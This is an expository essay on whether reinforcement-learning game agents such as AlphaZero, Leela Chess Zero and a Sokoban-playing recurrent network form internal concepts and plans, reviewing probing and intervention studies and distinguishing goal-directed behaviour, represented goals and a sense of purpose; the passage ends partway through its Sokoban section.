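# Whether a game-playing reinforcement-learning agent could form concepts that ground a sense of purpose

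## What the game agent is given, and what "concept" and "purpose" mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, observes a situation and chooses an action. A training process then assigns a number, the *reward*, to what happened, and adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more likely. In a board game, the reward can be just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Given little more than this reward and the rules, agents that began by moving at random have reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

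The reward signal defines success but includes no ideas about how to achieve it, such as what a threat, a safe king or a wasted move is. This raises the questions of whether the agent has to form such ideas for itself and, if so, whether they could support anything worth calling meaning, a goal or a sense of purpose. Researchers can make progress on the first question by looking inside trained networks. The second also depends on what "concept" and "purpose" mean, and both are hard to define.

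### One game and what it changes

Suppose the agent is a neural network that plays tic-tac-toe. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. This one takes in the contents of the nine squares and outputs a probability for each possible move, plus a number that estimates how the game will end. The probabilities make up the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The estimate is the *value*, the reward still to come from that position. The weights start out random, so the agent's play is more or less random at first.

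The agent plays X and opens in the top-left corner. O takes the bottom-right corner. The agent takes the top-right corner, which threatens to fill the top row, and O blocks in the middle of that row. The agent then takes the bottom-left corner. This creates a fork, or two threats at once, because the left-hand column and a diagonal each need one more X. O can stop only one and takes the centre. The agent completes the left-hand column, and the training process assigns +1.

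That is the only number the game produces, and it arrives after the last move. Nothing marks the fork as the move that mattered. The training process goes back over the four positions in which the agent moved and adjusts the weights so that the moves it made there become slightly more probable and the values of those positions rise slightly towards +1. After a loss, it shifts them the other way. A single game is a crude guide, because a poor move in a won game gets the same credit as a good one. Over thousands of games, poor moves also turn up in losses, and most of the undeserved credit cancels out.

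The loop does not need a network. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie made a tic-tac-toe player out of 304 matchboxes, one for each board layout it could face (rotations and mirror images shared a box). Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a move. To choose the machine's move, Michie shook the box for the current layout and looked at which bead rolled to the front. If the machine won, he returned each bead it had played to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw he returned each bead with one more, and after a loss he kept the beads out. After about twenty games, the machine was consistently drawing against Michie's best play.

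AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, runs the same loop on a grand scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a position *s* and returns move probabilities **p** and a value *v*. Its opponent in training is itself, an arrangement known as *self-play*. Before each move a program around the network conducts a *search*, an explicit exploration of possible continuations, and the network's outputs steer that search towards promising lines. The search returns its own, better-informed move probabilities **π**. At the end the rules give the result *z*: +1, 0 for a draw, or −1. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

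$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Winning therefore affects the policy indirectly. Training on game results improves the value estimate, which improves the search, and the policy is trained to match the search. Training ran for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions.

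Search is much older than learning of this kind. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the standard design of game programs, in which one function looks ahead and another scores each position, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero played in 2017, scored positions with features that people had written down: the worth of each piece, pawn structure, king safety, and the advantage of having both bishops. Its programmers had therefore supplied its chess concepts. AlphaZero was given an encoding of the board and the rules and learned to score positions in training, so anything in it that functions like "king safety" had to be learned too. It also searched far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million.

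During training, the result *z* appears in the formula that changes the weights but never among the network's inputs. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and the reward is normally no longer used. The finished AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish without losing any, and it would have played just as well if nobody had recorded the results. Agents with search still use some of the signal, because the search program applies the rules to any finished game it reaches while looking ahead. The network on its own has no such access. The reward is therefore mainly a *cause* of the agent's habits of play, and its existence does not settle whether anything inside the trained agent represents winning.

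### Susan, Greg and the magic square

The game that X won above has another description. Two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9, and nobody may pick a number twice. The first to hold exactly three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The first player picks 2 and the second 8; then 6 and 7; then 4 and 5; then the first player picks 9 and wins, because 2 + 4 + 9 = 15. Move for move, this is the same game, as a magic square makes plain:

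| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. These eight lines are the only ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9, so picking a number is equivalent to marking the square that contains it.

martinkunev uses the two games in *What is Ontology?*, a post on LessWrong's *Ontology* page. One agent, Susan, can add integers, and another, Greg, can find patterns in a grid. If they share a code of nine letters, one for each move, they can play each other even though neither has any use for the other's method. When Susan sends the letter *f*, she is picking the number 2, but Greg reads it as a mark in the top-left square.

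A *concept*, for an agent like these, is an internal distinction that groups situations and that the agent uses to choose actions. Greg has the concept "two in a line with the third square empty", and Susan has "two numbers whose missing partner is still free". Within the game, these concepts pick out the same positions and lead to the same replies. An *ontology* is the whole set of concepts in which an agent describes its situation. The two players' ontologies have almost nothing in common, since Susan's contains sums and odd and even numbers, while Greg's contains corners and neighbouring squares.

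The difference shows when the rules change. If the target rises from 15 to 16, Susan barely has to adjust. For Greg the new game is a mess, because 1, 6 and 9 now win even though they sit at the middle right, top right and middle left of the grid, which don't form a line. If diagonals stop counting, Greg adapts easily, but Susan has to memorise that 2 + 5 + 8 and 4 + 5 + 6 no longer win, because there is no arithmetical reason to exclude them.

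Good play, then, does not reveal which concepts a player uses, though this holds strictly only when players with different concepts make the same moves. In experiments on tic-tac-toe and disguised versions of it, Zhang (1993), *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, found that different representations of the same game can elicit different strategies, which largely determine how people go about solving it. Strong players' moves therefore give fewer clues to their concepts than the moves of struggling players, which may well reveal them.

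It can be proved that neural networks with identical behaviour can differ internally. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies a very simple network that multiplies its input $x$ by one weight matrix, $W_1$, and the result by another, $W_2$. If $Q$ is any invertible matrix, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel, but the activity in the middle of the network can look quite different. In one example, a network solves its task perfectly while its internal representations of the items trace the shape of an elephant.

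Braun and colleagues found a limit to this freedom. Networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have to use representations that reflect the structure of the task. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives a partial answer to how much freedom ordinary training leaves. It compared pairs of networks that had learned through different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs the accuracy came to match, yet a measurable difference in internal representation remained in all 16. About 3% of their individual predictions also differed, so the networks in these pairs behaved almost, but not exactly, alike.

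*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a network of four units with feedback loops to a simple one-way chain. At the moment when they respond, both produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of trials that only set the input and read that output can tell them apart. Recording from one interior unit can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording from all four units can do so after about four trials.

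### Looking inside

Evidence about an agent's concepts therefore has to come largely from its internal activity. Among other things, researchers look there for a *world model*, which is information inside the agent that can be used to predict the effects of actions. Some agents have a component designed to make these predictions. A *model-free agent* is built without one, but it might still develop a world model during training.

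*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without having a model of the game in any useful sense. The paper therefore requires a simple function that maps the network's internal activity to a simplified description of the world. No equally simple function may produce the same description directly from the input, because then the network would not have had to work it out. This standard is deliberately modest. It covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, so an agent could meet it just by working out from a list of moves where the pieces stand.

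The usual tool for such work is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a given concept from a network's internal activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treat a concept as a way of sorting what the agent observes into fixed classes, such as how many target squares in a puzzle are still empty. Their probe computes a score for each class *k*,

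$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where *g* is the activity and $w_k$ a set of weights learned for that class. They also train probes on the raw picture of the board. If those do equally well, the first probe's success says little about the agent, because the answer was easy to get from the board itself.

Even a probe that beats this baseline shows only that the information is present. An *intervention* tests whether the agent uses that information. Researchers change the internal activity and check whether the agent's behaviour changes in the way the concept predicts. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) shows why this second step is needed. It used reinforcement learning to teach tic-tac-toe to three small language models, then showed them boards that cannot arise in legal play. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, yet the models kept producing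 ordinary moves. The models did not use the distinction to choose their moves, so it was not a concept in the sense that Susan's and Greg's were.

Nagar and Tan also found that play can improve a great deal without the concepts a human coach would teach. Untrained models that had to answer in the required format found the best move at most 8% of the time, while trained ones found it between 27% and 76% of the time. Internally, the networks clearly represented whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, but represented forks and symmetries only faintly. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, the models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. But these models had read a great deal of text before they saw a board, and their reward came from matching precomputed best moves instead of from winning. They also still made many mistakes, so they are much weaker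 evidence about mastery than about improvement.

### Four things "purpose" can mean

Talk of what an agent is "trying" to do runs together at least four things.

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that reliably steers towards an outcome, whatever mechanism produces it. Michie's bead-filled matchboxes behaved this way, steering towards wins and draws although no bead or box represented winning.

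A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers action towards it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) emphasise that goals combine with knowledge about the world, as in the case of a rat that has learned its way to water in a maze. If experimenters move the water and the rat, with minimal training, stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that the water was its goal. If it keeps running the old route, it was probably acting from habit. The matchboxes would fail any test of this kind, since a new rule for winning would change their play only after many more games. In reinforcement learning, the reward can't substitute for such a test, because it is part of the training process and the test is about the agent. People may still infer the agent's goal from the reward, especially if they accept the reward hypothesis,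 on which goals amount to maximising accumulated reward.

A *sense of purpose* is an agent's grasp of an aim as its own, as mattering, and as organising its other aims. Abel and Ho use the Boston marathon as an example of a goal: it explains why someone follows a training plan, eats well and turns up at the start. A runner who entered because of a lost bet could do all of that. Another runner is raising money for research into the disease that killed her brother, has built her year around the race, and would feel she had abandoned something that mattered if she gave it up. Psychologists who study purpose mean something like the second runner's aim, which lasts and gives her life direction.

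The *concept of purpose* is the ability to think about purposes as such, one's own or another's. A spectator who watches the second runner pass and wonders what her purpose is has the concept, even if he has no purpose of his own. Similarly, a person in a deep depression may be able to explain everyone else's reasons for getting up in the morning while feeling no reason to get up themselves.

Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the next. A high win rate shows that the agent's behaviour is goal-directed, but little more. Probes, interventions and tests under changed conditions can provide evidence about whether it represents goals. An agent that talks fluently about purposes may have the concept of purpose, but its fluency doesn't show whether anything matters to it.

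An agent trained on wins and losses is likely to form concepts if the game is large enough. The matchboxes needed none because each layout had its own box, though even then Michie had to recognise the rotated boards for them. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and an agent could meet only a tiny fraction of them in training. To play well, it has to treat new positions like old ones that resemble them in some relevant way, which is already a kind of grouping. This doesn't tell us which concepts the agent would form, or whether a human player would recognise them.

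Views differ on whether concepts would be enough for purpose. On one view, only details are missing if an agent can represent winning, see how its smaller aims serve that goal, and keep to it when conditions change. On another, an agent could do all of that and still be in the position of the runner who lost the bet, or worse off, since she at least cares about keeping her word.

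## Chess: the concepts found inside AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

Chess is a good place to look for concepts inside an agent because people have written formulas for many chess concepts for programs like Stockfish. A researcher can compute such a concept for any position and check whether a network's internal activity carries the same information. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so any human concepts found in it did not come from human examples.

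### Reading human concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) carried out this check in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps on games it played against itself, with 800 search simulations before each move, and saved copies of the network during training. The network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which passes 16,384 numbers to the next. Those numbers are the internal activity that the probes read.

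In this study a concept is any function that assigns a number to a position. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" gives a score for one side's freedom of movement minus the other's. McGrath and colleagues borrowed many of these functions from Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 for more specific patterns such as forks and pins (a pinned piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it). For every concept, layer and saved copy, they fitted a probe to predict the concept's value from the layer's activity. A penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero so that it could use only a small part of the activity, because a less restricted probe might succeed by computing the concept itself.

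For graded concepts, the researchers fitted the probes on 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on 30,000 others. A score ($r^2$) of 1 means the probe predicts every value exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

Many of the probes did well. In well-trained copies of the network, they predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines all its other concepts, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 by the tenth layer. Probes could also detect whether a queen could be captured and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The mate threat result is especially interesting because it means the network must take some account of the opponent's possible replies before the search program has examined any.

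The probes read other concepts poorly or not at all. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop scored poorly in every layer, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. A disproportionate share of the failures involved pawns, perhaps because there are so many pawns on the board. A probe that can use only a few numbers will do poorly on information spread over the whole board, even if the network encodes it. A few concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in early layers and then faded. The network may use them as intermediate steps and discard them, or re-encode them in a form that a simple probe can't read.

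Many probes performed poorly until about training step 32,000 and then improved quickly. McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict the network's value estimate. Material, the balance of pieces on the board, began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled after 128,000 steps near the values in beginners' books, where a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

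Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied games between copies from different stages of training before he saw any of these numbers. He thought the copy from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth, while the copy from step 32,000 had a solid one. The main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. The concepts began to predict the value estimate in roughly the same order.

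A second training run produced much the same pattern of concepts, but habits of play varied more. After the opening moves known as the Ruy Lopez, two of four networks put about 90% of their probability on moving a knight to f6, and the other two put nearly as much on moving a pawn to a6. Chess theory rates these replies as about equally good. Chance can apparently decide between moves when the choice doesn't affect the result, but a player that misjudges material will lose games. Two runs are too few to say how far this holds for concepts in general.

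### What a probe leaves open

A probe with a good score may be detecting something that only accompanies the concept, and there is no particular value of $r^2$ at which a concept counts as present. The input already contains all the information about the position, so a layer can only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts were easier to read from the network's activity than from the raw input.

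Interventions would be stronger evidence, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Suppose a queen is pinned against its own king and open to capture. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so removing one threat creates another. The researchers could have altered the network's internal activity instead, but this risks putting it in a state that no real position would produce.

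McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The two programs therefore evaluate positions differently, and the human concept is a good approximation to something in AlphaZero but not identical to it.

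### How search passes concepts to the network

A study of another board game, Hex, suggests where such concepts come from. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides. One useful pattern is the *bridge*, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

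Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex at 21 points in training. They used probes to test whether the network encoded nine patterns of this kind. They also built boards on which the agent would lose unless it responded correctly to the pattern. For instance, if White played in one of the two empty cells of a bridge, Black had to fill the other at once.

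The agent with search began to pass these tests before the network alone did and before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers the concepts and the network learns them later, which makes sense because the network learns by imitating the search.

Search may not discover a *concept*, though. On these boards a wrong reply loses, and search can find the right one by playing the moves out. It could do this separately for each board without treating any two bridges as alike. On this reading, search supplies the correct answers, and the network forms the concept by grouping bridges together, because it has to produce a good move on a new board without playing anything out. The study can't confirm this, since it included no interventions to test whether the encoded patterns caused the moves.

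The agent learned about *dead cells* less well than the other patterns. In Hex, a dead cell is one that can't affect the result whoever fills it, so playing there wastes a move. At the end of training, the agent still filled them in a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it had little reason to avoid them, because a wasted move doesn't change the result if the game is already decided. A human player would find the concept useful, but the agent's reward depends only on who wins.

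### Concepts that human players lack

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the last stages of training had made a difference in these positions.

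For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it favours and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that there was a reason for the choice, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activity. They looked for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

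$z_t^{+}$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the favoured line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity at the same point in a rejected one. Each position in the favoured line has to score at least as high on $v$ as its counterpart. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps most of them at zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraint as written, so a usable version needs a margin between the two sides. If AlphaZero favours a line because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

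To check the method, the researchers first applied it to familiar concepts, using sets of puzzles with known strategic themes. When they pushed the network's activity along the vector for a theme, the network solved more of that theme's puzzles. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a probe would, but it tested the vectors for human concepts and not the new ones.

Most of the new vectors were of little use. Some captured ideas that people already had, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate was *teachable*. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions that exemplified the concept. They trained this student to imitate the finished version's move probabilities on some of those positions, then tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a student on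 random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on a useful concept should improve the student's performance on new examples of that concept more than training on random positions does. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The remaining candidates also had to be novel. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted a set of basic patterns of activity from each collection. They then approximated each concept vector using a limited number of patterns from each set. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better reconstruction at every number of patterns they tried. This requirement removed another 27.1%. The test measures how well a concept matches the activity that typical human games produce, so a concept might pass even if players know it well but seldom reach positions that call for it.

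In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, a square it could have reached in one move. The detour takes an extra move, but it lures the pawn forward, which weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle moved the bishop directly to e3, and called the detour "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players also use bishops to provoke pawn moves. Any novelty is in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas.

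### Four grandmasters

The final test was whether people could learn these concepts. Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports the scores as percentages, without names. The numbers of correct answers given here are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

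| Grandmaster | Before | After | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are very small. Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth player's gain was one puzzle. The puzzles before and after were different, so the second set may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero games for as long. Such players might have improved too, just by getting used to AlphaZero's style. Kramnik already knew that style well because he had worked on the earlier study.

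The lessons also failed in some cases. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space and active pieces before the lesson, but missed it in another puzzle on the same theme afterwards. The players' comments suggest that they could follow the ideas once they saw them, even when they called the moves "not natural". AlphaZero seems to have concepts that humans lack but can understand, at least among those that passed the filters. The filters favoured concepts that one player can pass on to another, so they would tend to exclude any that are more foreign to humans.

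Schut and colleagues also noticed that AlphaZero sometimes chose slow, strategic wins where a person would have simplified the position and finished the game. Its training doesn't reward quicker wins, but people benefit from them because they get tired and run short of time.

### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Its newer networks are transformers, the kind of network language models use, and they keep a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores at a particular square.

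Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether a Leela network considers future moves even when no search program is running. Leela's developers had trained the network to imitate the search results of an earlier Leela model, which explicitly looked ahead, rather than through self-play. But the network had to produce its move in a single pass, and it might have done so by recognising patterns on the board.

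The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one, White gives check by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move to h4.

To find out, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle that altered the best move but would barely affect the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activity at one square from the altered version into the original. Early in the network, the square where the boards differed had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the largest effect often came from the destination of White's *next* move (h4 in the example). Replacing the activity there in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first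 move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity at the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found a component that often carried information from the destination of the later move back to the destination of the first. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind, cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the destination of White's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when fitted to a network with random weights.

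The results apply only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, many of them involving sacrifices. They also concern one line of moves at a time, so they don't show that Leela compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined this question in the same network, using 609 puzzles with two good continuations, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activity at a square that mattered later in one continuation often made Leela more likely to start the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

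Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh (counting both players' moves), though the signal for the seventh was weak. The component that carried information backwards mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another mattered more in other positions. Both findings are consistent with planning, but also with a large store of learned patterns, some specific to checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban, where interventions can change an agent's plan, provide more direct evidence about planning.

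### Features nobody asked for

Unlike the researchers in these Leela experiments, who knew in advance what they were looking for, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) started from the network's activity in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied BT4, a stronger Leela network, which they describe as part of a family trained with AlphaZero's method of self-play and search. Without search, BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100, the level of a strong amateur.

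The method replaces each part of the network with an approximation built from 16,384 simpler units, called *features*, of which only 30 may be active on any square. With so few active at once, each feature tends to take on a fairly specific role. The researchers then looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it responded to, and wrote a rule to test the guess. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule. *Recall* is the share of the squares fitting the rule where the feature was active.

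| What the feature responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A square with an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Every square, when the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Every square, when the predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Unlike the others, the last two features don't depend on what is on the square. One signals that the player is almost certainly winning, and the other that they are almost certainly losing. The winning signal is usually right when it appears, but it is absent from more than half of the squares where it should appear under the rule. Other features may cover those cases, or the rule may be too crude. Both features are in the last of the network's 15 layers.

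Lin and colleagues also used features to investigate a mistake. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. It gave 26.1% to a different queen capture. Such mistakes are rare. Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

The network did have the relevant information. The checkmate works because a white bishop protects the queen on h7, and three features carried information about the bishop's reach to that square. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. The checkmate also works only because Black's rook can't defend h7. Copying a feature for the rook's protection onto that square, as if the rook defended it, reduced the probability to 9.3%.

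The mistake depended on a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues switched off the feature that registered this pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. They argue that the pawn made White's position look secure, which biased the network towards slower moves and made it less sensitive to the immediate win.

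A simpler explanation may be that the pawn capture on g7 also wins, so the game's result gives the network little reason to prefer the immediate checkmate. Without the pawn on g2, White's king may be too exposed for a slower win, leaving checkmate as the only good move. The network's choice would then resemble AlphaZero's slow wins and the wasted moves in Hex, and would not be much of a blind spot. Strong players do have real blind spots, though. For example, one superhuman Go program lacked a basic concept of the game.

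### A goal or a gauge?

BT4's high-value feature is the closest thing in these studies to an internal sign for "winning". It plausibly represents a likely win, but a represented goal also has to steer action, and there is no evidence that this feature does. Lin and colleagues showed that changing features for pawns, bishops and rooks changed the moves, but they report no such experiment on either value feature. A signal that appears on every square also would not obviously favour one move over another, although it might affect the style of play, for example by making it more cautious.

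The low-value feature is active when the network is losing, but that doesn't mean the network aims to lose. The high-value feature marks the other end of the same scale, so its activity alone doesn't show that the network aims to win. Similarly, nothing in a fuel gauge makes full better than empty. Whether either end of the scale is a goal depends on how the rest of the system uses these features.

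In the complete program, the search uses the value estimate to choose moves. The estimate can also substitute for the actual result of a game. In four-fifths of the self-play games in the study by McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero resigned as soon as its estimated expected score was 5% or less. The case for a represented goal is therefore stronger for the network and search together than for the network alone. But people wrote the search program, including its rule that higher values are better.

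The network's representations of future moves are better candidates. In Jenner and colleagues' example, activity at h4 carries information about a rook move that hasn't happened yet, and disrupting activity at such squares makes the first move towards the checkmate less likely. BT4 has a feature that Lin and colleagues interpret as marking squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate, although the rule they tested it with covers only check. When they made h7 look defended, this feature weakened and the mating move became less likely. These states seem to represent particular outcomes and influence the moves that lead to them, so they may count as small, temporary goals. They could also be intermediate steps in a learned response that connects a certain board pattern to a certain move.

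The experiment with the rat and the water suggests that we could tell the difference by changing which outcome is worth reaching. Suppose the rules changed so that a player who is checkmated wins. A search program given the new rule would try to get checkmated whenever it could see that far ahead, with no further training. The network's value estimates and move probabilities would still reflect the old rule, so it would presumably still recommend the rook move to h4. If a small amount of retraining reversed its play in all kinds of positions at once, that would suggest its mating patterns depend on a common representation of winning. If it had to unlearn the patterns one by one, they would look more like habits. None of these studies tried this test.

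## Sokoban: an agent that makes plans without being built to

The chess experiments did not settle whether a network that seems to look ahead is planning or only recalling patterns. Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, allows a more direct test because researchers can write a plan into the agent's network and see whether the agent carries it out.

The boards in these studies are 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four target squares. The agent pushes a box one square by stepping into it, and solves a level by getting every box onto a target. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so many mistakes are permanent. For example, it can't move a box out of a corner.

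A move that looks like progress can lose the level. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target takes one move, but it blocks the corridor. The agent has to push the near box out of the way first.

The reward here is more informative than a win or a loss. In the study by Bush and colleagues, the agent received 10 for solving a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and −1 for each box it pushed off one, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. The reward therefore encouraged the agent to put boxes on targets, but gave no hints about routes, dead ends or the order in which to move the boxes.

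### The agent and the definition of planning

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent. It is model-free and has no search program. Its network is *recurrent*, so activity from one step feeds into the next and can serve as memory. The version in the later studies has three layers and makes three passes through them, called *ticks*, before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, so its memory resembles a stack of 32 sheets, or *channels*, each with the same layout as the board.

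Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. Their agent solved 99% of new levels, and it solved more when they made it stand still for a few steps before its first move. Both results look like planning, though a large collection of rules of thumb might also produce them.

Bush and colleagues looked inside a copy that solved 97.3% of new levels. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The predictions don't have to come from a separate world model. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as just a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. By these definitions, a network could have a plan without searching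 for one.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each of the two concepts has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill it in only after the level had ended. A fork or a pinned queen in chess, by contrast, can be worked out from the rules and the current position alone.

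The probes received the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. Their scores combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. In the second layer, they scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions of box pushes and 0.82 to 0.83 for the agent's own approach. Baseline probes given only the contents of the same square scored zero for three of the four directions. Because that baseline is easy to beat, the researchers also gave both kinds of probe the surrounding block of nine squares. The baseline probes then scored 0.40 to 0.42 for box pushes, while the probes of the second layer scored 0.93 to 0.94.

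The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of upcoming moves in order. Probes trained to read such a list from the network's activity did only slightly better than probes given the board itself. The plan seems to be more like a set of directions attached to squares on the board than a list of moves.

### Time to think

If the arrows are a plan in progress, they should improve as the network keeps computing. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks per level. Over those ticks, the arrows became better predictions of what the agent later did.

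In corridor levels like the one above, the agent solved at least half of those with a two-square corridor without extra thinking time, but needed three thinking steps to do as well when the corridor was 14 squares long. In the examples the researchers showed, the agent at first planned to walk straight into the near box and push it onto the target. Meanwhile, another part of the planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once this part reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan and chose to push the near box elsewhere.

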